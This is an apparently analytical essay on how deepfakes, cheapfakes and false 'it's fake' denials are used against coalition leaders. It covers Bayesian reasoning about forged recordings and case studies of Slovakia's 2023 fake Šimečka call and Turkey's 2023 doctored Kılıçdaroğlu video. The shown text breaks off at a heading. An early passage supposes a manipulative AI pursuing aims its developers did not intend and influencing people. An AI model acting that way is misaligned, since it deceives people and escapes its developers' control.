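# Deepfakes and false denials as weapons against coalition leaders

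## Why recordings matter to a coalition and its leaders

Synthetic media is audio, images or video that AI generates or alters. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Political operators have used deepfakes to discredit candidates, and some politicians have dismissed genuine recordings of themselves as deepfakes. Both practices exploit doubt about what a person said, so they do the most harm where a group depends heavily on one person's word.

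Coalitions are often groups of that kind. A coalition is a set of parties, movements, states or firms that keep separate interests but act together against a common opponent. Its members may distrust one another, sometimes with good reason, and agree on little except whom they oppose. Many coalitions therefore rely on a unifying leader whom several members accept as spokesperson, candidate or negotiator.

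No human coalition has yet faced a manipulative AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and influences people to achieve them. The closest evidence comes from opposition alliances and their candidates, though the analogy is only partial.

### What a unifying leader does

Opposition parties have a practical reason to combine. In *Bet on Big-Tent Opposition Electoral Coalitions to Defeat Democratic Backsliding*, Feldman and McCoy (2024) collected 448 elections for president or prime minister between 2013 and mid-2023 and picked out the eighty in which the opposition faced a candidate or party that was eroding democracy. Oppositions that built a full coalition across unusual political divides won half the time, compared with 23 percent for those that built none. Partial coalitions, which attracted too few partners or broke into rival blocs, won 13 percent of the time.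 Circumstances may explain some of the gap between partial coalitions and none. In the countries where democracy had eroded furthest, oppositions formed partial coalitions in a third of elections, and no opposition strategy won.

The leader's first service to such an alliance is to give its members one person to rally behind. Dewan and Myatt (2008), in *The Qualities of Leadership*, worked out why that helps. In their model, each activist in a party wants to back the best policy and also wants to back what the other activists back, without knowing either. The activist's best choice is a weighted average of two guesses:

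choice = w × (expected best policy) + (1 − w) × (expected average choice of the others)

Here w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the activist puts on being right relative to being united. A leader's speech improves both guesses because each listener learns something about the policy and also learns what everyone else has just heard. From this, Dewan and Myatt conclude that a leader who conveys an imperfect opinion with perfect clarity has more influence than one who conveys a perfect opinion unclearly, since followers can unite only around a message they all understand in the same way.

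The model describes activists in a single party, though its results hold if the activists have fixed policy differences, provided those differences are unrelated to what each of them knows. Coalition partners disagree more than that, but the mechanism still suggests that if some partners believe a recording is a real confession and others believe it is forged, they will interpret the leader's next speech differently. The leader would then be of little use as a rallying point, even to partners who believe she is innocent.

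A unifying leader also brokers deals between the members and vouches for the promises that result. Before Brazil's 2022 election, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva chose as his running mate Geraldo Alckmin, a centre-right politician he had beaten in the 2006 presidential election. Feldman and McCoy report that commentators thought the choice brought in moderates who might otherwise have stayed away. Such deals need the consent of voters as well as party leaders. Gandhi and Ong (2019) point out in *Committed or Conditional Democrats?* that an opposition coalition has to persuade its supporters to overlook the compromises and vote across party lines. A small party's supporter who votes for another party's candidate has little security beyond the word of the people who made the deal.

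Venezuela in 2024 shows how a leader's credibility can help a coalition. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Announcement, Nobel Peace Prize 2025* (2025) calls the opposition politician María Corina Machado "a key, unifying figure" in a movement that had once been deeply divided. When the government blocked her candidacy, she backed Edmundo González Urrutia, who came from a different party, and hundreds of thousands of volunteers mobilised across party divides to watch the polls. The vote counts that the opposition collected showed a clear win for González, which the government refused to accept. The ban kept Machado off the ballot but left her credibility intact, so she could still use it to support González. A successful smear would have damaged that credibility.

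Damage to a unifying leader hurts a coalition more than damage to one member party. A scandal that ruins one party loses the coalition some of that party's votes, but the other members can keep their distance. When a scandal ruins the shared candidate, all the members lose their candidate at once and have to agree on another, which was their hardest decision the first time. Balta and Demiralp, who studied Turkey's opposition alliances in the 2019 local and 2023 general elections, found that coordination was more difficult without a charismatic presidential candidate to bring the factions together. They also found that as parties grow more hopeful of winning, they become more willing to ally but less willing to nominate a strong leader, because they start to worry about how they will share power afterwards. Partners choosing a replacement candidate would have the same worries and less time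 to resolve them.

Some coalitions never agree on a single candidate. Maina (2026), in *United opposition and the presidential system*, an opinion piece about Kenya, described an alliance held together more by its opponent than by a common programme. One party leader had endorsed a candidate while sharing a platform with a rival candidate, and another said that the parties had no agreed formula for choosing between them. An attacker cannot break such an alliance by bringing down one person, but the alliance also lacks the rallying point that would make it worth having.

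### Smears, shields and the liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, gave the subject much of its vocabulary. The two law professors worried first about fabricated recordings used to damage a leader, which may be called smears, and paid particular attention to their timing. An election is a "decisional chokepoint", a short period in which people make a choice they cannot take back, and a fake does most damage if it appears early enough to circulate but too late for the victim to expose it. Their example of a failure was the Russian operation against Emmanuel Macron in France in 2017, which mixed altered documents into a dump of stolen ones. It failed partly because the attackers released the material early enough for Macron's team and the press to point out its flaws.

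A smear can use a cheapfake, which is a misleading recording made without AI by ordinary cutting, splicing or relabelling. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, review the recordings that circulated in India's 2024 election campaign and judge that a cheapfake had the most effect. Someone had cut a genuine speech by a senior minister to reverse its meaning, and the clip spread through the same channels and at the same speed as the synthetic ones.

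The opposite manoeuvre, which may be called a shield, is for a leader caught by a genuine recording to claim that it is fabricated. Chesney and Citron named the benefit the liar's dividend, since the claim is plausible only because real fakes exist. The liar can manufacture a second recording that contradicts the first, which is risky because an expert may expose it, or simply denounce the true recording, which takes almost no effort. The argument in *Deep Fakes* implies that the dividend grows as the public becomes better educated about deepfakes.

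A denial can be useful even if it is eventually rejected. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses international criminal trials, where a commander who appears on video giving an unlawful order may claim that somebody cloned his voice. Even if the court eventually rejects the claim, it may delay the trial and lead to an expensive dispute between experts. Delay is more useful to a politician a week before a vote than to a defendant.

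Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, distinguish two ways a false denial can protect a leader. They tested both in survey experiments, with weaker results against video than against text. One is to spread uncertainty among people who want to know what happened. When images of police violence in Catalonia appeared in 2017, the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said that he had seen fake photographs dating from 2012 and advised patience. The other is to rally loyal supporters against an enemy, which gives them a reason to stop asking what happened. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called tapes of his derogatory remarks phony and accused his opponents of releasing them to hijack a ceremony for Martin Luther King Day, although experts had confirmed the recordings.

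### Three audiences

A coalition leader has three audiences, and the kind of denial that works depends on which one is listening. The public decides by voting, usually on a fixed date and with no private knowledge of the leader. The leader's own followers are already attached to the leader, and an attack may strengthen that attachment if they believe an enemy is behind it. Allied leaders know more than either group because they have dealt with the leader, and they have a narrower concern, which is whether the promises made to them still hold.

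Different recordings therefore damage a leader with different audiences. A tape of a candidate discussing how to rig a count would hurt her mainly with the public. A tape in which she mocks a partner's voters, or promises the same ministry to two parties, might not interest the public but could end the alliance. An attacker can choose which audience to target, and the leader can choose which to address in her reply, though what she says to please one may offend another. A denial that blames traitors inside the coalition, for example, may please her followers but insult the allies who were prepared to believe her.

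Allied leaders also cannot act on their private judgment alone. Chesney and Citron imagine a deepfake that appears during a summit meeting. The governments involved may have intelligence services that can spot it, but it can still inflame public opinion enough to stop one side from signing an agreement. Likewise, an allied party leader may be fairly sure that a recording is false and leave the coalition anyway, because her own members believe it or because she expects the other partners to leave. The second reason is the coordination problem in Dewan and Myatt's model, with w close to zero.

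### How far a recording should move an ally

Smear and shield rest on the same piece of reasoning, and a little arithmetic makes it plain. Suppose an ally hears a recording in which the leader appears to betray a partner, and cannot tell from the sound whether it is real. Let p be the ally's belief, before hearing it, that the leader did the deed. Let r be the chance that a genuine recording would surface if she did, and f the chance that a fake would surface if she did not. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

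belief after the recording = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The top line is the chance that the leader is guilty and a real recording came out. The bottom line adds the chance that she is innocent and somebody released a fake. (A fake might also surface about a guilty leader, a complication the formula leaves out.)

In the illustrative figures below, r is 0.2, so one betrayal in five would leave a recording that reaches the allies. The figures compare a trusting ally, who began at 10 percent, with a distrustful one, who began at 50 percent.

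| Chance of a fake if the leader is innocent (f) | r divided by f | Trusting ally believes | Distrustful ally believes | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 100 | 92% | 99% | 7 points |
| 0.05 | 4 | 31% | 80% | 49 points |
| 0.2 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

When fakes are rare, the recording nearly settles the matter, and the gap between the two allies' opinions shrinks from 40 points to 7. When f rises to 0.05, the same recording leaves the trusting ally doubtful and the distrustful one fairly convinced, so they are further apart than before they heard it. The gap between these two allies is widest, at 50 points, when a genuine recording is three times as likely as a fake. When the two are equally likely, the recording carries no information and each ally keeps his original opinion.

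In the second row, both allies applied the same rule to the same recording with the same values of r and f, so neither made a mistake. But the distrustful ally now sees the other as a dupe or an accomplice, and the trusting ally sees the distrustful one as eager to believe the worst. An attacker who wants to split a coalition does not need to convince everyone, and may do better with a fake that convinces only the members who were already suspicious.

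The column headed "r divided by f" measures the strength of the evidence. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper about false positives that generative AI produces in science, writes Bayes's theorem as a multiplication in which the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times this ratio. It argues that the ratio changes almost entirely because of f, since r is already close to its maximum. With leaked recordings r may be low, but the conclusion is much the same, because cheap voice cloning raises f and leaves r roughly unchanged. Two other points from the paper also apply to recordings. A more lifelike recording is no better as evidence if a forger could have produced one equally lifelike. A hundred accounts that repost a single file add almost no evidence to the first post, because all the posts share one origin.

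A shield works by raising the listener's estimate of f. An ally learns very little from a bare denial, since guilty and innocent leaders both deny. But if the leader also reminds a trusting ally how easily anyone can clone a voice, and the ally's estimate of f rises from 0.002 to 0.05, his belief in a true accusation drops from 92 percent to 31 percent. A general warning from a fact-checker or an election commission can have the same effect, as the corollary about public education implies. A smear, by contrast, works best on allies who still think fakes are rare.

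An honest leader can use the mechanism too. According to *Deep Fakes*, Macron's team planted false documents throughout its computer system before the 2017 leak, so that nobody could safely assume a stolen file was genuine. Timing also matters, because f changes from day to day. An ally who considers who gains might think a fake is more likely than a real leak two days before a vote. With f at 0.4 and r still at 0.2, even the distrustful ally's belief would fall from 50 percent to 33 percent, and the recording would count in the leader's favour.

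Darapaneni and colleagues apply the same theorem to a voter who sees a political recording that has passed a fake-detector. They assume the detector catches 70 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. The chance that the recording is real is then 97 percent if one recording in ten is synthetic and 88 percent if three in ten are. Signatures on genuine recordings would change the result. These figures look much more reassuring than those in the table, mainly because they concern the average political recording, whatever it shows. An ally is judging a particular accusation against a particular person, and if the accusation was improbable to start with, even a modest supply of fakes is enough to keep it improbable.

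All of this depends on quantities that nobody knows. No count includes the genuine betrayals that left no recording, or the fakes that an attacker considered and dropped. The general problem predates deepfakes. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, treats a closely related ratio, of false reports to accurate ones, as a kind of "lie factor", which the person judging the evidence has to estimate from what he knows of the witness. Allies will estimate f differently. A partner who has seen the leader's enemies forge things will set it high, and one who thinks talk of deepfakes is the usual excuse will set it low, so the real gap could be wider than the table shows. The value of f can also change because, as Darapaneni and colleagues say of their own model, campaigns and platforms choose the supply of fakes. Campaigns will presumably make more of them where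 they work.

People also reason from loyalty. Chesney and Citron expected that awareness of deepfakes would give an excuse to anyone who wished to reject an unwelcome fact. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied how Sudanese social media users responded to disputed recordings of public figures, and concluded that they relied more on their politics and the source's reputation than on any technical sign of forgery. Someone who reasons this way starts with the belief and picks whatever estimate of f will protect it, instead of working from r and f to a belief. The table shows how much allies would disagree even if they were all trying to get the answer right, and actual allies will often do worse.

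## Slovakia 2023: a fake phone call two days before the vote

Slovaks elected a new parliament on 30 September 2023, nine months after the previous government collapsed. Robert Fico, who had resigned as prime minister in 2018 amid protests over the murder of the journalist Ján Kuciak, wanted to return to office and end military aid to Ukraine. His main rival was Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal, pro-European party Progressive Slovakia. Šimečka was not yet a unifying leader, because no alliance had adopted him as its shared candidate. Still, neither man could expect to govern without partners.

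Two days before the vote, a recording appeared in which Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the election with Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N. The conversation never took place. Fico's party, Smer, won, and the foreign press soon asked whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time.

### Thursday 28 September

The clip lasts two minutes and thirteen seconds and has audio and subtitles over still photographs of the two supposed speakers. The press-freedom group IPI, which reconstructed the case with the German newspaper taz, published a translated transcript. The imitation Šimečka is counting on votes from Roma settlements and mentions a bigger budget. The imitation Tódová asks whether she will win a raffle, apparently a disguised bribe, and he assures her that she risks probation at most.

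Tódová was a shrewd choice of second victim because she had reported for years on corruption around Fico. Anyone who believed the clip had a reason to distrust her newspaper, Denník N, which was one of the first places a doubtful listener would look for a rebuttal.

The times below come from IPI and from *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023). Kőváry Sólymos traced the clip for the Investigative Centre of Ján Kuciak, a Slovak newsroom.

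| Time in Bratislava | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone creates the video file, according to data that Telegram preserved |
| 10:43 | The Russian state agency RIA Novosti reports a statement by Sergei Naryshkin, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwards the clip to his public Telegram channel |
| About 15:00 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on his two personal Facebook accounts |
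| 15:20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová a link, and her newspaper goes to the police |
| 15:45 | The news agency AFP, which checks facts for Facebook's owner, Meta, begins to examine the clip |
| 15:58 | Denník N posts a short statement that the clip is a hoax |
| 16:00 | The clip is spreading on TikTok and mailing lists |
| 16:41 | The police post a general warning about manipulated recordings |
| 21:51 | AFP publishes its finding |
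| 22:47 | Denník N publishes a longer rebuttal with a statement from the interior ministry |

Naryshkin accused the United States of using blackmail and bribery to secure a victory for Progressive Slovakia, and mentioned Šimečka. His statement clearly resembles the clip, but accounts disagree about which came first. RIA Novosti's report is timestamped 11:43 in Moscow, which was 10:43 in Bratislava, although IPI's timeline converts it to 9:43. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) places the statement about two hours after Harabin's post. If 10:43 is right, the video file was created about forty minutes before the agency's report appeared, so its maker was not reacting to that report. The maker may still have seen the original statement, whose exact time is unknown, and the soundtrack may be older than the file.

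Daniel Milo, who then headed the interior ministry's Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats, thought Russia might have been behind the clip but said he could not prove a connection with Naryshkin's statement. The Slovak foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador over the statement, and the embassy denied the allegations of interference.

The clip has been traced only as far as a private Telegram account named "Gabika Ha", from which Harabin forwarded it. He had forwarded material from that account at least 27 times, including photographs by someone who seems to have spent a day with him earlier that month. Harabin told Kőváry Sólymos that he did not remember sharing the clip. His spokesman later told taz that sharing it had been a "private decision".

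Both victims immediately denied the conversation. Šimečka called it a "colossal, evident piece of nonsense" on X and accused his opponents of producing "another" fake with an AI voice, according to ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023). *Slovakia's election deepfakes show how AI could be a danger* (Levine and Savoia, 2023) reported that the far-right party Republika had posted the earlier fake, which had him planning to raise the price of beer. Tódová laughed when she first heard the rigging clip because it was so crude, but she took it seriously once friends wrote to her that colleagues with university degrees believed it.

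AFP relied on human judgment because its fact-checker, Robert Barca, knew of no affordable, reliable detector for synthetic audio. He consulted specialists and listed the passages where the intonation was unnatural. AFP wrote that no tool could identify AI content with certainty, but that the recording contained several anomalies and the voices did not sound natural. Josef Šlerka, a Czech data analyst, agreed that the clip was fake but could not tell how it was made.

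Barca also estimated that the clip reached over 100,000 people on Facebook and at least 30,000 on Instagram. Kőváry Sólymos gives the same figures as views, in which case it reached fewer people, since some would have watched more than once. Marček's posts drew about 50,000 of the Facebook views, and Harabin's Telegram channel drew another 13,000 views. Facebook had about 3.5 million users in Slovakia, so 100,000 people would be roughly 3 percent of them. Nobody counted the people who received the clip by email or private message.

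On Friday evening, the Russian state channel Rossiya 1 broadcast an interview in which Harabin said there were many signs that the election was rigged. He does not mention the recording in the transcript IPI published, but his claim and the recording supported each other.

### Why the clip was hard to stop

Slovak law bans campaigning and polling in the 48 hours before an election, and the clip appeared just after this silence period began. According to The Dial, neither the media nor the government could publish specific statements about the recording. Officials could say only that it concerned the chairman of one of the parties, and the police named nobody in their warning. Such a warning casts doubt on every recording, including genuine ones, and voters can't tell from it whether a particular clip they heard is fake.

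The silence was incomplete, since Denník N, AFP and Šimečka all responded the same day, but the law still put the heaviest restraint on the institutions best placed to reply. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, call the silence period a remnant of the era of legacy media. When a few newspapers and broadcasters carried most political news, restricting them gave voters two quiet days, but the rule does little to restrain hundreds of personal accounts. Chesney and Citron had warned about fakes that appear too late for the victim to expose them, and a silence period makes that deadline two days earlier. An exception for official statements about specific forgeries would help, but a government could abuse it by declaring an embarrassing recording false while nobody was free to dispute the claim.

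Facebook's rules also had a gap, because Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only AI-made video that showed people saying things they had not said. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, explained this limit in a later case about an altered video of President Biden. The Slovak clip was a video file, but its pictures were ordinary photographs and only the sound was forged. In February 2024 the board urged Meta to extend the policy to audio, according to Axios' *Oversight board urges Meta to revise its policy on manipulated media* (2024).

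The gap probably mattered less than it might seem, because Meta could also act through its fact-checkers. Facebook labelled the clip as false the same day, after AFP's analysis, and by late evening Meta had begun to block posts. Marček's copy was still up, with its label, in November. Most of the delay came from the checking, which took AFP about six hours after outside experts, not Meta, alerted Barca to the posts, and a rule against forged audio would still have required someone to establish that the clip was forged.

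The clip spread through messaging apps and email, where nobody could stop it or fully track it. Telegram had not signed the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation, and the clip remained available there after other platforms had blocked or labelled it. According to the Central European Digital Media Observatory (CEDMO), it also spread through WhatsApp and through chain emails that included a transcript. The transcript may have been more useful to the attacker than the audio, because people who only read it could not hear the strange pauses and flat intonation that revealed the fake.

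The largest measured audience was nevertheless on Facebook, where the clip spread mainly through personal accounts. Researchers could hardly follow it there either, because CrowdTangle, the tool Meta then offered them, covered only public pages, public groups and verified profiles. Kőváry Sólymos found twenty posts about the clip in that data, some of which debunked it.

### Three police investigations

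IPI's *Deepfake audio of Denník N journalist offers worrying example of AI abuse* reported that Tódová filed a criminal complaint for defamation and harm to her rights. On 9 January 2024 the prosecutor's office refused to open an investigation, and Tódová said it told her it saw no recognisable offence. CEDMO attributes the first refusal to the police, who reportedly thought the recording too unpersuasive to justify a criminal case. That reasoning is odd, since the clip had more than 100,000 views and some viewers believed it.

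A prosecutor disagreed and ordered a new investigation. The Coalition For Women In Journalism welcomed the decision in March 2024 in *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová*. The police questioned Marček, who said he did not know what a deepfake was, and the administrator of a Facebook group, who insisted that the election had been rigged. They did not question Harabin, the first public figure known to have shared the clip, or ask technical experts to analyse the file's metadata. The police ended the investigation in October 2024, saying they could not trace the perpetrator.

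Tódová complained again, and the prosecutor reopened the case and told police to focus on identifying who made the recording. That order began the third police investigation and is the latest reported step. The maker remains unknown, so any claim about who made the clip, or why, is inferred from its content and timing.

### Did the clip swing the election?

The argument that the clip affected the result starts with its timing. It went viral when Šimečka had two days to respond and the law restricted what others could say for him. A week earlier, 30 percent of voters were still undecided, and Coda Story describes the two main parties as neck and neck in the polls. Exit polls put Šimečka ahead, but Smer won with 22.9 percent of the vote to just under 18 percent for Progressive Slovakia.

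Telling the events in that order suggests that the recording caused Šimečka's defeat. *A fake recording of a candidate saying he'd rigged the election*, by Devine, O'Sullivan and Lyngaas for CNN, moves directly from the viral recordings to his loss. The summary above The Dial's article says the video swung the election, but the article itself concedes that the effect can't be measured definitively.

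De Nadal and Jančárik think this story ignores most of what happened in Slovakia. They attribute the exit-poll error largely to Fico's supporters, many of whom distrusted pollsters and refused to talk to them. Fico's message had a ready audience even without the forged phone call. De Nadal and Jančárik point out that only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election and that more than half already believed stories about election manipulation. Pro-Kremlin websites and social media profiles had been active since at least 2010. Almost four in five Slovaks saw Russia as a traditional Slavic brother, and support for Ukraine had weakened as energy worries and resentment of refugees grew.

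Their point about exit polls is stronger than they make it. Pollsters question people after they have voted, which was two days after the clip appeared, so the exit poll would already have included any voters whom the clip had turned against Šimečka. The gap between the exit poll and the count therefore measures polling error. It is not evidence that the clip changed votes, unless the clip somehow made Fico's voters less willing to answer.

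Forecasts made before the vote are a better baseline. The report on Rossiya 1, a partisan Russian state channel, cited sociologists who expected 18 to 25 percent for Smer and 15 to 20 percent for Progressive Slovakia, and both results fell within those ranges.

Smer's lead of about five points is also evidence against a decisive effect. Each voter who switches from one party to the other changes the gap by two votes, so the clip would have had to move about 2.5 percent of all voters from Šimečka to Fico to produce the whole lead. The known Facebook views equal about 3 percent of the country's Facebook users. The comparison is rough because voters and Facebook users are different groups, but on those figures nearly every view would have had to come from a different Šimečka supporter who then voted for Fico. Unmeasured spread by email and messaging could make the audience several times larger,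 but a large share of it would still have had to switch.

The other factors that De Nadal and Jančárik list do not rule out an effect from the clip. Distrust explains Fico's popularity, but the two authors also say that it is hard to imagine "more fertile ground for the deepfake". Even so, that distrust probably did not lead the clip to change more votes. Someone who already expected Šimečka's side to cheat learned little from a clip in which he seemed to admit it, and was probably not going to vote for him. The clip could have helped Fico more by bringing such people to the polls, or by keeping a few lukewarm supporters of Progressive Slovakia at home. An effect too small to decide first place could still matter, because parties need 5 percent of the vote to enter parliament. Republika, which had campaigned on election fraud, won 4.75 percent.

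Measuring any of this would require a record of how the same people intended to vote before 28 September, how they voted on the 30th, and which of them heard the clip in between. Even that would not isolate the clip's effect, because people in pro-Fico Telegram channels were more likely both to hear it and to vote for Fico anyway. Researchers would also need exposure that was close to accidental. They might, for example, compare local results in similar districts where Facebook happened to show the clip to many users or to few. Meta presumably has the viewing records for its own platforms, but no one has a complete record of the emails and private messages. No published investigation or analysis of the case mentions having such data.

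Other alleged influences on the election make the clip's effect harder to judge. In April 2026 an opposition party alleged that Fico and two ministers may have misused a migration crisis before the 2023 vote in cooperation with a foreign power, according to TASR's *'Slovakia' Party Files Criminal Complaint Against Fico Over Sabotage* (2026). Six days earlier, in TASR's *Premier* (2026), Fico said that Britain's Foreign Office may have interfered in the same election, but admitted that he had never reported it to the police. Neither claim is proven. The clip may have changed some votes, but it probably did not decide who came first.

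### Politicians who vouch for a fake

Two politicians brought the clip much of its known audience. Fico said nothing about it, so he could benefit from the story without vouching for it. Marček did vouch for it. "If this recording is real, and I have no doubt of that," he wrote, then Progressive Slovakia was finished and a dark cell awaited its leader.

De Nadal and Jančárik see such conduct as a danger that discussions of the liar's dividend tend to miss. A politician can present a deepfake as genuine while claiming to believe in it. He does this to attack rivals rather than to deflect accusations, but it is just as hard to punish because nobody can prove what he believed. Marček told Kőváry Sólymos that he received about 300 messages and emails and posted what he liked. He left the clip online after Facebook had labelled it false, which weakens the defence of an honest mistake but does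 not disprove it.

A repost by a former minister or member of parliament adds almost no evidence, but it can still persuade followers, who may assume he has his own sources. The same assumption could do more harm in a coalition, because party members often take their leader's word about what an ally has done.

Harabin, who had shared the clip, stood for president in March 2024 after the candidate of the far-right Slovak National Party withdrew in his favour. He won 11.7 percent of the vote, somewhat less than in 2019.

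### Šimečka and his possible partners

Two weeks after the election, IPI reports, Fico agreed to form a government with Hlas and the far right. None of the published reconstructions mentions a party that cited the recording when choosing its partners, or one that became less willing to work with Šimečka because of it. This is only weak evidence that the clip had no effect, because the reconstructions focus on how it spread and do not examine the coalition talks. Hlas had an ordinary reason to choose Fico, who had finished first. The clip was also poorly suited to dividing allies, since its transcript names no party that might have governed with Šimečka and contains no broken promise or private insult to a partner.

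The recording might have mattered more if Šimečka had won. A recording in which a candidate plans to rig an election is most useful to people who want to reject his victory, and Naryshkin had already made that easier by predicting that Washington would secure one. Parties considering a coalition with Šimečka would then have had to join a government that many of their own voters thought had stolen the election. Because Fico won, the fraud story lost its immediate use, and all the main parties, including Republika, accepted the result.

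## Turkey 2023: a doctored video against an alliance's candidate

Unlike Šimečka, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu was the single candidate of a formal opposition alliance when he ran for president of Turkey in 2023. A week before the election of 14 May, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan showed a rally a doctored video in which Kurdish militants seemed to endorse Kılıçdaroğlu. Four days later Muharrem İnce, a minor opposition candidate running against Kılıçdaroğlu, left the race, in part because an anonymous account had posted a sex tape that he called a deepfake.

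### Six parties and one candidate

Kılıçdaroğlu led the secular, centre-left Republican People's Party (CHP), the largest of the Nation Alliance's six members. His partners were the nationalist Good Party, the Islamist Felicity Party, the centre-right Democrat Party, and DEVA and the Future Party, each founded by a former Erdoğan minister. According to DFRLab's *A snapshot of Turkey's information environment prior to the presidential election*, the alliance promised to restore the parliamentary system and limit the powers that a 2017 referendum had given the president.

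Kılıçdaroğlu had a natural claim to the candidacy as head of the alliance's largest party, but Meral Akşener, the Good Party's leader, walked out for three days in March because she thought the mayor of Istanbul or Ankara had a better chance of winning. She came back after the other leaders promised both mayors vice-presidencies.

The six also needed voters from outside the alliance. The pro-Kurdish HDP, the third-largest party in parliament, backed Kılıçdaroğlu for president without joining the alliance. It faced a possible ban over alleged ties to the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which it denied having. The PKK took up arms against the state in 1984, and more than 40,000 people have died in the fighting, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Turkey, the United States and the European Union list it as a terrorist group. Kılıçdaroğlu therefore needed votes from nationalists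 who hated the PKK and from Kurds whose party the government accused of links to it.

### Fourteen seconds on a screen

At a rally on 7 May at Istanbul's disused Atatürk Airport, Erdoğan asked the crowd whether his "national and local citizens" would vote for such people, and pointed to a screen. The 14-second clip was broadcast live on television, as Banet reported in *Disinformation adds dark note to pivotal Turkish election* (2023). It opened with Kılıçdaroğlu smiling and inviting viewers to join him at the ballot box. Then it cut to Murat Karayılan, a founder and senior commander of the PKK, who seemed to answer "Come on" while militants clapped along to Kılıçdaroğlu's campaign song.

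In *Fact check*, for the German broadcaster DW, Ünker and Sparrow (2023) found the first half of the clip 37 seconds into Kılıçdaroğlu's own advertisement. His words, the movement of his right arm and the young people behind him all matched. The next shot in the advertisement shows two women leaving a building. Through an image search, they traced the Karayılan footage to an August 2021 video from Firat News, a Kurdish agency, in which he talked about the start of the PKK's armed struggle. Reuters instead traced the PKK images to a video from about ten months before the election, in which militants cheered their jailed leader. The clip may have used both videos, or one of the checks may have found the wrong original. Both PKK videos were older than Kılıçdaroğlu's candidacy.

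The video was already online when Erdoğan showed it. Teyit's *The State of Information Disorder* (2023), a review of the campaign by a Turkish fact-checking organisation, dates its first appearance on social media to early May. Some news sites then ran it under the headline "CHP-Qandil Collaboration", a reference to the mountains in Iraq where the PKK has its base. Turkish Minute (2023) reported that in October the journalist Altan Sancar named the account Büyük Türkiye ("Great Turkey") as the first to spread the video. Meta had removed that account as part of a network of 60 Facebook accounts, 37 pages and 20 Instagram accounts, which it connected to four Turkish social media agencies. The network had spent about $667,000 on advertising for everything it promoted, and the claim that it launched this clip is Sancar's.

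Sancar had also reported in July that the CHP missed an early chance to respond. According to his account, relayed in Duvar English's *CHP ignored warnings about montage video during election campaign*, campaign staff warned the party's leaders that the clip could reach millions of people, and wanted well-known figures to attack it harshly. The leaders answered that they would do what was necessary after winning the election.

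### An ordinary edit

Several outlets called the video a deepfake. Duvar English's *President Erdoğan displays montage video to link CHP and PKK* (2023) used both "montage" and "deepfake", and the Alliance for Securing Democracy (2023), an American research group, wrote that the regime had used deepfake technology. The fact-checkers disagreed. Ünker and Sparrow concluded that the video did not appear to be a deepfake, and Teyit classed it as a cheapfake. The traced footage supports them, since the clip could be made with a cut, an overlaid picture and a borrowed song, and neither check found a synthetic voice or face.

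AI played a minor part in the affair. The profile photographs on the fake accounts were probably AI-generated, according to Meta's report, as quoted by the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Voice cloning was also available. Meyer noted in *Turkey's deepfake-influenced election spells trouble* (2023) that one Twitter user claimed to have trained an AI on Kılıçdaroğlu's voice and produced his campaign speech in flawless English.

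A cheapfake limits its maker to recordings that already exist. An editor could put Kılıçdaroğlu next to Karayılan but could not easily make him promise Karayılan anything. That would have required a forged voice like the one in the Slovak clip. The cheapfake was also easier to disprove. AFP's checker in Slovakia had no original for comparison and had to cite unnatural intonation as evidence, while fact-checkers in the Turkish case could show people the source videos. Teyit published its analysis within hours of the rally, and bne IntelliNews dates DW's to the following day. Software that looks for traces of AI would have helped little, because both halves of the video were genuine.

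On 2 May Kılıçdaroğlu warned of "dirty deeds" involving online manipulation and claimed that foreign hackers working for Erdoğan's team were preparing deepfakes for the last days of the campaign. This was prebunking, a warning about an expected falsehood before it appears. But it directed attention to sophisticated forgeries from hidden sources, whereas the one Erdoğan himself presented on live television five days later was crude.

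### Between nationalists and Kurds

The video attached a false claim to the true one that the HDP had endorsed Kılıçdaroğlu. Erdoğan frequently accused the HDP of ties to the PKK, and a nationalist who already disliked sharing a candidate with the HDP could take the video as showing that arrangement. The Slovak clip named no partner and made no comparable connection.

Other forgeries repeated the accusation. DFRLab found a fake advertisement in which Kılıçdaroğlu promised to release Abdullah Öcalan, the PKK's jailed leader. It also found a paid Facebook advertisement that cut a speech by the CHP's Istanbul chair so that she seemed to welcome terrorist propagandists. On the day of the airport rally, protesters in Erzurum threw stones at a campaign event held by Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, and shouted about the "bastards" of Öcalan. DFRLab attributes the attack to the terrorism accusations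 generally, and nothing ties it to the video.

A smear that exploits this division is hard to answer because both halves of the coalition hear the reply, and defending Kılıçdaroğlu's patriotism to one group of voters could make him less attractive to another. İmamoğlu told citizens that the CHP had no link to the HDP, whose voters the alliance needed. Before the runoff, Kılıçdaroğlu also adopted a more nationalist tone, and DW quotes him accusing Erdoğan of negotiating with terrorists behind closed doors. He presumably meant the peace talks of the previous decade, which many Kurds had supported.

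The allied leaders did not abandon Kılıçdaroğlu over the video. Ahmet Davutoğlu, the conservative leader of the Future Party, was among those who criticised Erdoğan for defending it, according to Turkish Minute (2023). The leaders had negotiated with Kılıçdaroğlu for months, but their voters had mostly seen him on television, so the video could more easily change the voters' opinion of him.

### "Montage or not"

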